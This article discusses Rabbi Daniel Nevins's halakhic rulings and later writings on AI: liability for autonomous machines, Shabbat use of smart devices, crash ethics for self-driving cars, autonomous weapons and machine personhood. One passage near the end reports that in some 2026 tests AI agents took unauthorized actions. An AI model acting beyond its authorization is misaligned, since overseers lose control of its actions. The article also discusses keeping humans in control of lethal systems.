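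The law of agency does not establish whether the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user is liable, so Nevins turned to the law of damage by one's animals. Under that law, an owner owes more for harm that the animal could be expected to do than for a sudden rampage. In his February commentary, he discussed the Talmud's case of a chicken that breaks things with a string caught on its foot. Liability depends partly on whether someone tied the string to the bird or left it lying about. Nevins insisted that someone must be responsible for a self-driving car, even though so many people contribute to it that all of them might escape blame.

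Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, had argued in 2018 that passengers should usually be exempt. They relied on Nahmanides, who distinguished ploughing with a yoked animal, which is a tool in the farmer's hands, from driving a loaded donkey, which walks of its own accord. A self-driving car steers, stops and changes its route by itself, so they thought it was more like the donkey. Nevins calls their treatment of damages excellent but limited. He worries that people could use the same reasoning to escape their duties altogether, and he quotes the Orthodox rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, who warned that a brilliant thief might commit a perfect crime by indirect means and owe nothing. Nevins suggests that rabbis could be lenient on ritual matters, which are between people and God, and stricter about acts that hurt other people.

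He did not turn this suggestion into a rule on compensation, so the question he had left open in February was still largely open in June. He says in the body of the responsum that the people who make, sell and use a machine should share liability in some way, but the formal rulings at the end do not cover damages.

### Asking a machine to work on Shabbat

Nevins reasons that if a smart oven is a tool, asking it to cook on Shabbat amounts to cooking, but if it acts independently, the person who asks has caused the work only indirectly. He concludes that the person is partly responsible, and so classes a spoken request to a machine as a *shvut*, a rabbinic restriction that is easier to set aside than a biblical ban. Typing the same instruction remains forbidden as a form of writing, as in his 2012 ruling on electricity, and only the need to save a life overrides that.

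Nevins models his treatment of spoken requests on the rule against asking a non-Jew to do forbidden work on Shabbat. Rabbis relax that rule for the sick, for human dignity and for the sake of a mitzvah, and Nevins thinks the rule for machines should be at least as lenient. He cites a Talmudic discussion of a traveller who is still on the road with a purse when Shabbat begins. It is generally better to tie the purse to a donkey than to hand it to a person, because the donkey is not a person.

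A self-driving car may therefore take someone who is ill, frail or disabled to a place within the local limits of Shabbat travel. A healthy person should not summon one to cross town, and nobody may use the leniency to order services for after Shabbat. People may arrange a machine's work before Shabbat, as long as it does not spoil the day's rest. Nevins takes this concern for rest from Nahmanides too, who pointed out that someone could avoid every forbidden labour and still spend the day weighing fruit, moving stones and keeping a shop open.

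Pamela Barmash voted for the responsum but would have approached the question differently. In *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins* (2019), she cites Deuteronomy, where the Israelites rest so that their servants may rest as they do. She adds that Jews in many periods had to rely on non-Jewish labour on Shabbat and developed complicated rules for it. If machines become sophisticated enough, she wants rabbis to study that history before they write guidelines. Nevins had used the same body of law, but mainly to work out the position of the Jew who makes the request, whereas the verse Barmash cites is about whoever does the work. She proposes no rule of her own, and it is hard to tell where her approach would lead. Because machines do not get tired, a rabbi could even cite the verse to support using a robot so that a human worker can rest.

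### The unavoidable crash

The responsum's most detailed example is a car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a hazard that would endanger its passenger. Nevins approaches it through two Talmudic cases. In the first, one of two travellers holds a canteen with only enough water to get one of them to safety. Ben Petora said they should share it and die together. Rabbi Akiva ruled that the one holding the canteen should drink, because "your life precedes the life of your fellow". In the second, a local lord orders a man to kill someone or die. Rava told the man to accept death, and asked why he thought his blood was redder than his victim's. Under Akiva's rule the car would hit the pedestrian, while under Rava's it might have to swerve.

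Nevins found a way to combine them in the responsa of Ephraim Oshry, a rabbi in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust. Oshry held that people may protect their own lives even if this passively endangers someone else, but may not actively kill. On that basis he justified handing out work permits to half of the ghetto's workers, although this made the others more likely to die. He also cited a ruling by Moses Isserles that a person who sees harm coming may save himself even if the harm then falls on another.

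From these sources Nevins derives a rule for vehicles in three steps:

1. If a collision threatens, the car should try to avoid danger to everyone, by swerving, braking or accelerating.
2. If it cannot avoid a collision, it should avoid killing or badly injuring people, even at the cost of property.
3. If it cannot avoid the risk of a death, it should put its own occupants first. It should not leave the road to spare a pedestrian unless the risk to them is small, but it should slow down or change lanes if it can do so while still protecting them.

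The rule works reasonably well for the case Nevins had in mind, where the pedestrian is in the road ahead and the car stays on course rather than turning toward someone else. According to a medieval comment reported in Jachter's *Self-Driving Cars* (2021), a man whom others throw at a baby need not give up his life to avoid crushing it, since nobody can assume that the baby's life is worth more than his. This gives Nevins some support, but the comparison is imperfect because a car can still steer.

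The two rabbis disagree again if the positions change. If a lorry blocks the road and the only escape is onto a pavement where a woman is standing, the third step, read alone, requires the car to save its passengers by running her over. Rava would forbid that. Just before the steps, Nevins writes that a car should never intentionally kill, even if its passenger dies as a result. But he left this limit out of the steps themselves, so an engineer who coded only the steps would miss it.

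Isserles's ruling is also a less secure precedent than it appears, because Orthodox rabbis disagree about how it applies to programming a car. As Jachter explains it, a landowner may build a barrier against a coming flood even if the water then enters his neighbour's field, but once his own field has flooded he may not divert the water next door. J. David Bleich, whom Nevins had opposed on brain death, compares programming the car to building the barrier, because the programmer acts before anyone in particular is in danger. Sprung takes a similar view. Rabbi Reiss replies that if diverting the water is wrong, so is building a device in advance that will divert it automatically. He also doubts that a rule about property can be used to decide who lives.

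Bleich and Reiss were debating whether a car may kill one bystander to save five people, a version of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Nevins discusses that puzzle at length, but his three steps do not settle whether a car whose passengers are safe should turn from five pedestrians towards one. The Ḥazon Ish, a leading halakhic authority of the twentieth century, devised his own version and could not reach a definite answer, according to Mosaic's *Finding an Answer in Jewish Law to the Ethical Problem* (2020). The uncertainty matters to drivers as well as engineers, since halakhah might forbid driving a car programmed to make the wrong choice.

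Nevins also mentions the difficulty that Akiva and Rava were talking to people. A car has no life of its own to put first, so Akiva's rule applies to it only if we assume that the car should protect its passenger first. Nevins does not defend that assumption against the pedestrian's point of view. He says that writing a principle into software would probably make people more likely to comply with it in an emergency.

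### Weapons and medicine

Nevins himself records the strongest objection to keeping humans in charge, which is that machines might make better decisions. Human error causes about 90 per cent of the more than 30,000 road deaths in the United States each year, and soldiers make worse decisions when they are afraid. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that people have a poor moral record in war and that autonomous weapons could prevent unlawful attacks. Yoni Brafman, a colleague at JTS, went further and argued that if machines came to act more ethically than people, using them might be obligatory as well as permitted. A rabbi cannot easily dismiss this argument, because the duty to save life overrides most other commandments.

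Part of Nevins's answer depends on the technology of the time. He doubted that an armed robot could reliably tell a child with an ice cream cone from a soldier with a pistol, since AI systems matched patterns without understanding what a situation meant. Better machines would weaken that argument, but not his argument about accountability. If a weapon can choose its own targets, commanders may release it without fear of being held personally responsible for the deaths it causes. Jewish law requires almost unobtainable evidence before a court may execute a murderer, and it condemns a defender who kills an attacker when a lesser injury would have stopped him. Berman adds that the kosher laws require a human being to slaughter an animal for food, so halakhah should be at least as careful about taking human life.

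Nevins would prefer armies not to use autonomous weapons against people at all, because he doubts that humans would keep constant control once such weapons were in service. Failing that, he requires a human to direct any lethal force against people, even if this means having operators on duty around the clock. He accepts autonomous defences against missiles and malware.

This position is hard to reconcile with his treatment of cars. Nevins wants humans consulted on every life-or-death decision unless the delay would itself endanger life. There is no time to consult anyone in a crash, so the exception covers nearly every crash. A general could claim it too, since military strategists already complain that waiting for human approval disadvantages their side. The formal ruling omits the exception and requires humans to authorize lethal actions "whether in transportation, medicine or in warfare".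 A self-driving car can meet that standard only if its programming counts as advance authorization. Nevins's best reply would be that a car's programming is meant to spare everyone, while a weapon's is meant to kill someone. That would justify treating them differently, but it would make the machine's purpose matter as much as human supervision.

The ruling gives medicine much less space. Nevins cites evidence that well-designed virtual assistants improve patients' outcomes, and notes that the assistants of the time taught patients and monitored their behaviour but did not diagnose them. He asks whether such a system could one day act like a health care proxy, who makes decisions for a patient who cannot. The ruling does not allow this where life is at stake, though a machine may still advise the human who decides.

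### The golem and the person

The idea of a machine as a person has an old precedent in the golem, a humanlike being that rabbis in legend made by mystical means. In the Talmud's story, Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Ze'era, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. The family of Tzvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi born in 1660, said that an ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, had made such a man, so Ashkenazi took up the legal question of whether a golem could count towards a minyan.

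Ashkenazi decided against counting a golem in a minyan, though he saw a case for it. According to the Talmud, someone who raises an orphan is credited as though he were the child's parent, so a golem made by a righteous man might count as his offspring. Against this, Ashkenazi reasoned that Rabbi Ze'era would not have destroyed a golem that could help make up a minyan. He also read a verse in Genesis as limiting murder to the killing of someone formed inside a human being. His son, Jacob Emden, classed the golem as an animal in human shape. Emden also passed on a family story that Elijah had feared his golem would destroy the world, and that it scratched his face while he was disabling it.

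Nevins defends using such fantastical material by arguing that great legal authorities took it seriously. But it is less helpful for judging machines than golems, because the golem's most obvious defect was that it could not speak, and Nevins conceded in 2019 that machines might generate speech. In *Thinking about AI* (2023), he wrote that language models had surprised even people who had long studied the subject. Ashkenazi's test of human birth would exclude every machine, but Nevins calls it reductive.

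He therefore bases his refusal on machines' lack of an inner life. In his view, moral agency comes from having a body and being accountable. People know that they can suffer and die, and they feel responsibility and guilt. He draws on the theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel, who found the essence of being human in concern for others, gratitude and reciprocity. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano had suggested that within about a decade engineers could build a computer that described its own awareness much as people do. Nevins answers that a machine might imitate such reports and still feel no responsibility for anyone.

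Some people fail this test. Infants and people with severe brain damage may feel neither guilt nor gratitude. Nevins sees the problem, and replies that they still belong to a class of beings who have these capacities. But then they are persons because they belong to the human family, which is close to the birth test he found reductive. His argument is stronger as a reason not to give machines authority over people than as a definition of a person. It also leaves open what rabbis should do if a machine really had such feelings. A rabbi quoted in an earlier Times of Israel report, *Are you ready for robot prayer quorums?*, thought that a self-aware AI made by a Jew would probably count as Jewish.

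Nevins rules that artificial agents do not become human, much less members of the covenant, and so cannot perform a mitzvah, but they can help a person perform one. A robot may bring a prayer book or tefillin to someone who cannot move, but that person has to say the prayers. A machine may also help with a visit to the sick, as long as a person begins and completes the visit.

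## Articles and lectures on AI since 2019

Nevins finished the ruling more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He has since written about AI in a newspaper article and in posts on Torah readings, and spoken about it in synagogues and on television. These pieces are shorter and less formal than a responsum, and no committee votes on them, but they show which of his arguments he kept once machines could hold a conversation.

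### Machines that speak

Nevins wrote his 2023 article, *Thinking about AI*, as head of a day school where language models had already entered the language arts courses. It describes how machines have moved from applying rules written by people to learning from texts, images and sounds and drawing conclusions from them, much as small children recognize patterns long before anyone teaches them grammar.

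This was awkward for him because, in the golem stories, silence marked the golem as artificial. The medieval commentator Rashi wrote that humans have an additional vitality because they possess intelligence and speech. Nevins concedes that people can no longer be sure either is unique to them. He cites books on the abilities of animals, trees and fungi, and he takes that year's screenwriters' strike as a sign of how good AI's writing had become.

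In reply, Nevins looks for the foundation of human worth in people's relationships to one another, to morality and to God, not solely in speech or intellect. He holds that a person who cannot speak or has limited cognitive abilities is still a person, with the divine image and full human rights.

This argument defends disabled people well but doesn't fully answer the challenge of talking machines, because it shows only that someone can be a person without speech. Language models raise the opposite question, whether speech is enough to make something a person, and examples of people who don't speak can't answer it. Nevins therefore needs another reason to exclude machines, and the article gives two. The first is that AI has no sense of meaning and bears no responsibility for its errors. The second is that human life is sacred because people are "made from other people in the image of God".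 This second reason is close to the test of human birth that he had called reductive in 2019. He may have returned to it because, unlike speech, it covers every human being.

Older rabbis gave speech more weight than his reply suggests. According to Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, the Talmud commentator Samuel Eidels identified speech with the higher soul that the golem lacked. Jacob Emden noted that the golem could apparently hear, since Rava sent it on an errand, and that the law counts a person who hears but cannot speak as mentally competent. He resolved this difficulty by arguing that the golem had merely understood gestures, like a dog trained to fetch. Gershon Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic rabbi, argued that a deaf-mute person has the capacity for speech and only a physical obstacle to using it, whereas the golem lacked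 the capacity.

Leiner protected people who cannot speak by crediting them with speech in a deeper sense. A machine that really converses would be harder to dismiss on his reasoning than on Nevins's. Leiner even allowed that a perfectly righteous person could create a complete human being.

Nevins's concern for people who struggle to speak also appears in *Stuttering Sacred Speech* (Nevins, 2026), a post that does not mention AI. It discusses Moses, who told God that he was "not a man of words". A midrash holds that the Torah healed Moses's tongue. Nevins suggests that the Israelites may instead have learned to be patient with his stutter, and adds that some disabilities are permanent and need permanent accommodation.

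In the 2023 article, Nevins also asks whether people who hear a sermon written by ChatGPT have fulfilled the mitzvah of Torah study. He does not rule on the question. He says that study is valuable for what the words mean to the person who studies and lives by them, and that a thumb drive full of sacred texts knows nothing. By that standard, listeners who took ChatGPT's sermon to heart would seem to be studying Torah, but a pupil who handed in an essay written by a machine would not.

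### Agents that act for their users

By 2025, AI companies were selling agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *Chukat 5785*, Nevins (2025) connects them to a verse in Numbers about a person who dies in a tent. He quotes Jonathan Wittenberg, the London rabbi he would later succeed, on how life is precious because it is brief, and adds that mortality may be "the essence of our personhood". Maimonides saw the body mainly as a limitation, but Nevins sees it as where people learn, through pleasure, pain, joy and shame.

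He then asks what penalty an AI agent could face for wrongdoing, and considers shame, fines, corporal punishment and execution. Since none of them applies, he concludes that machines without effective oversight should not have autonomous power to act in the world. This goes further than the 2019 ruling, which required human authorization for lethal actions and otherwise mostly tried to keep liability with a person.

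A Talmudic passage that Nevins quotes supports the conclusion more strongly than he shows. If someone sends a fire with a child or a mentally incompetent person and it does damage, no human court can punish the sender, though heaven will. If the messenger is competent, the messenger is liable. An AI agent looks more like the child, so the victim would have nobody to sue. Under the courtyard precedent that Nevins relied on in 2019, however, the owner pays. He does not reconcile the two precedents, but uncertainty about which one applies is a good reason to be careful about what machines are allowed to do.

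The post ends with a less convincing claim, that only an embodied individual can make moral decisions with due responsibility. Taken literally, this would exclude God, whom Nevins has just described as having no body. Courts also fine companies, which have no bodies and feel no shame. Nevins could answer that a company's directors have bodies and feel shame, but so do an AI system's owners and makers.

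On January 26, 2026, he gave a lecture to Or Zarua, a New York synagogue, which was held online because of a blizzard. *Don't Delegate Your Soul* (2026), the synagogue's announcement, warns that letting machines decide and act for people can weaken human abilities and lead to "catastrophic consequences for humanity". Neither danger had much place in the 2019 ruling. The announcement doesn't specify the catastrophe, but it mentions autonomous weapons just before, so he probably had those in mind more than a machine that seizes power. It proposes familiar restraints, namely the laws on damage by domesticated animals and the rule against requesting labour on Shabbat. The announcement indicates what he planned to discuss but gives little evidence of how he argued it.

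### The Louis Jacobs lecture

On July 6, 2026, in his first days as a London rabbi, Nevins gave a lecture at New London Synagogue on whether Judaism can survive the AI revolution. Masorti Judaism, which hosted the lecture, published a brief and admiring summary, *The 20th Annual Louis Jacobs Memorial Lecture* (2026). The JC, the Jewish Chronicle's website, quotes him at length. The two accounts agree on his main points, but neither covers his reading of the sources in any detail.

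Nevins began one argument with military drones. Pilots used to watch a video feed and could call off an attack, until each side learned to jam the other's signals. Armies then gave the drones their own maps and targeting information and let them operate without pilots. Nevins asked whether a drone would detect the children around a troop carrier that had since moved from an empty field into a town.

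In 2019 he doubted that humans would keep constant control of such weapons, and his account of the jamming supports that doubt. But jamming also makes his own rule, that a human must direct the attack, harder to follow. Nobody can direct an attack over a jammed link, so the rule would ground the drone when its army most wants to use it.

His other main example was a self-driving car that has learned to match the speed of the traffic and breaks the limit along with everyone else. The police stop it while its user is asleep in the back. Nevins thought the user had "a pretty good defence" in blaming the engineers. He wanted guardrails to stop a machine from simply following the majority. The problem in this example comes from what the car learns by watching people, whereas in 2019 he had mainly asked which principles engineers should put into a car.

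For liability he returned to the law on damage by animals, this time to the goring ox. He suggested distinguishing between a machine that its user could reasonably expect to be safe and one with a record of problems, as the rabbis did with oxen. This is a start on the question of compensation that the ruling left open. But an ox has its own history, while thousands of cars run the same software, so it is unclear whether one car's crash counts as a warning to all the owners, or whether an update gives the car a clean record.

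In 2019 Nevins had treated a spoken request to a machine on Shabbat as a *shvut*, but in the London lecture he considered a machine that needs no request. He imagined a coffee-maker that recognizes each member of the household and has the right drink ready. He asked "What is lost" when a machine can anticipate every wish, even if halakhah permits its use. The objection rests on the purpose of Shabbat, and it would apply to a human butler as well. Masorti Judaism reports that he also saw a place for carefully considered technology that lets disabled people take part with dignity, and that he warned about biased decisions, misinformation and surveillance.

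Nevins held that humans are distinctive because they form relationships as people who know that they will die, owe one another something and can feel pride and shame. He recommended Shabbat, without phones or screens, as the time to cultivate these relationships. An earlier sermon at a New York synagogue had challenged this idea (Central Synagogue, 2023). It listed reason, creativity and empathy as traditional candidates for the divine image in people, and observed that AI was getting good at all three and that people use chatbots for companionship every day. Nevins can reply that such companionship is one-sided, because the chatbot has no life to lose and owes its user nothing. That reply is plausible, but it depends on what the chatbot lacks inside, which is harder to establish than whether it can speak.

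Nevins returned to the subject that autumn with "Atonement and AI", the latest post on his website. He wrote it for Yom Kippur, the day of atonement, which fell on September 20 and 21 according to The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Yom Kippur*. The post opens with the legend in which the angels try to stop Moses from receiving the Torah. In the Talmud's version, Moses wins by asking whether angels have parents to honour or any temptation to steal. The story fits Nevins's view that the Torah is for beings with bodies.

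### The premises of 2019

Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) reprinted a passage from the ruling that describes the machines of its time as usually following predetermined "if … then" rules. They could not set "independent goals" or refuse an order within their operating limits. Nevins wrote that this was so "currently", which left open the possibility that it would change. He also thought that AI had made little progress in grasping meaning.

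Much of this is now out of date. Language models do not work from a list of predetermined rules, and commercial chatbots routinely refuse requests. By late 2026 AI agents were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and choosing the intermediate steps themselves. In some tests that year, agents also took unauthorized actions. People still usually set the overall task, so what Nevins wrote about independent goals still applies, but more narrowly. His remark about meaning is harder to defend. In 2026 AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. This does not show that a model experiences anything, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only matches patterns.

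The arguments that relied on these premises are now weaker. The comparison with Rav Sama's courtyard no longer fits chatbots that refuse requests. Whether an armed robot can tell a child from a soldier is now an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one weapon to another. The 2023 article's claim that AI has no sense of meaning now needs its own argument.

Nevins still relies on arguments from accountability. In London, according to The JC, he wanted a human involved wherever a life is at stake "because humans feel responsible" and others can hold them to account. Greater machine capability does not refute this argument, though it means more is lost by keeping a fallible person in charge.

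### Reception and rival views

Martin Cohen, a fellow Conservative rabbi, came to the ruling in November 2019 through presidential candidate Andrew Yang's warnings about jobs lost to automation. His essay, The Ruminative Rabbi's *Robots* (2019), calls the ruling incisive and well researched. Cohen thought the main question was whether an autonomous machine could count as a person. Nevins had answered no, but Cohen considered the eventual outcome "entirely up in the air". He also credited Byron Sherwin, who published a book on golems in 2004, with being the first to see that golem legends could guide a halakhic approach to technology.

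Grossman's praise counts for more in one respect, because he has served as a judge on rabbinical courts and writes from outside Nevins's movement. He knew of no large rabbinic literature on AI and singled out the ruling as "thoughtful, detailed, and comprehensive", but he did so in a footnote, more to recommend the ruling than to assess it.

The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham rejects the instinct behind much of Nevins's position. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, he argues that the fear of letting machines decide matters of life and death is mostly psychological. Human drivers disagree about the right choice in an unavoidable crash, so a legislature or an ethics committee might as well set a standard for cars. Engineers can correct a faulty program almost at once, while people repeat the same mistakes every year. He sees no essential ethical difference between autonomous weapons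 and older automated ones.

Abraham applies the same reasoning to halakhah. Menashe Klein, an Orthodox authority, reportedly preferred a Torah scroll checked by a person who erred to one checked by a computer that did not, which Abraham finds absurd. He argues that rabbis today lack the formal authority of the ancient high court and that people rely on them because they are experts. If software passed the ordination exams and its rulings satisfied experienced rabbis, people could rely on it too. He thought software could already write sermons, since they are neither right nor wrong, but would take longer to produce good legal analogies.

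His argument is strong when the only question is who makes fewer mistakes, as in judging a damaged letter in a scroll. It is weaker for the kind of ruling Nevins writes, in which a rabbi weighs precedent against the harm a decision may do and then has to live among the people it affects. But Nevins's principles do not rule out having a machine draft a responsum for a rabbi to judge.

Nevins's view that AI is a tool has support well beyond his own movement. Student's Orthodox essay *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age* (2026) bases its whole argument on that view. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone warned that people who ascribe a soul to AI risk turning a tool into an idol.

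Mois Navon, a rabbi and former senior figure at the driving-technology company Mobileye, also calls AI a machine but accepts that a model could in some circumstances count as human. In ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026), he recalls telling the founders of Anthropic that if they believed their model Claude was human, they were employing slaves. Nevins has worried more about treating a machine as a person than about the opposite mistake.

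Others find the whole discussion too mild. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, reports that Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis see the technology as a threat to the entire social fabric. The law committee does not seem to have answered either camp with a ruling on generative AI. Nevins's website shows none among his recent responsa, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits his May 2026 ruling on organ donation.

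Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, complains that Jewish classes and sermons dwell on what it means to be human instead of how to protect humanity. This criticism fits the end of Nevins's London lecture fairly well, because his main remedy there was stronger relationships and a day without screens. It is less fair to his 2019 ruling, in which he told engineers and armies what they may not build or use.
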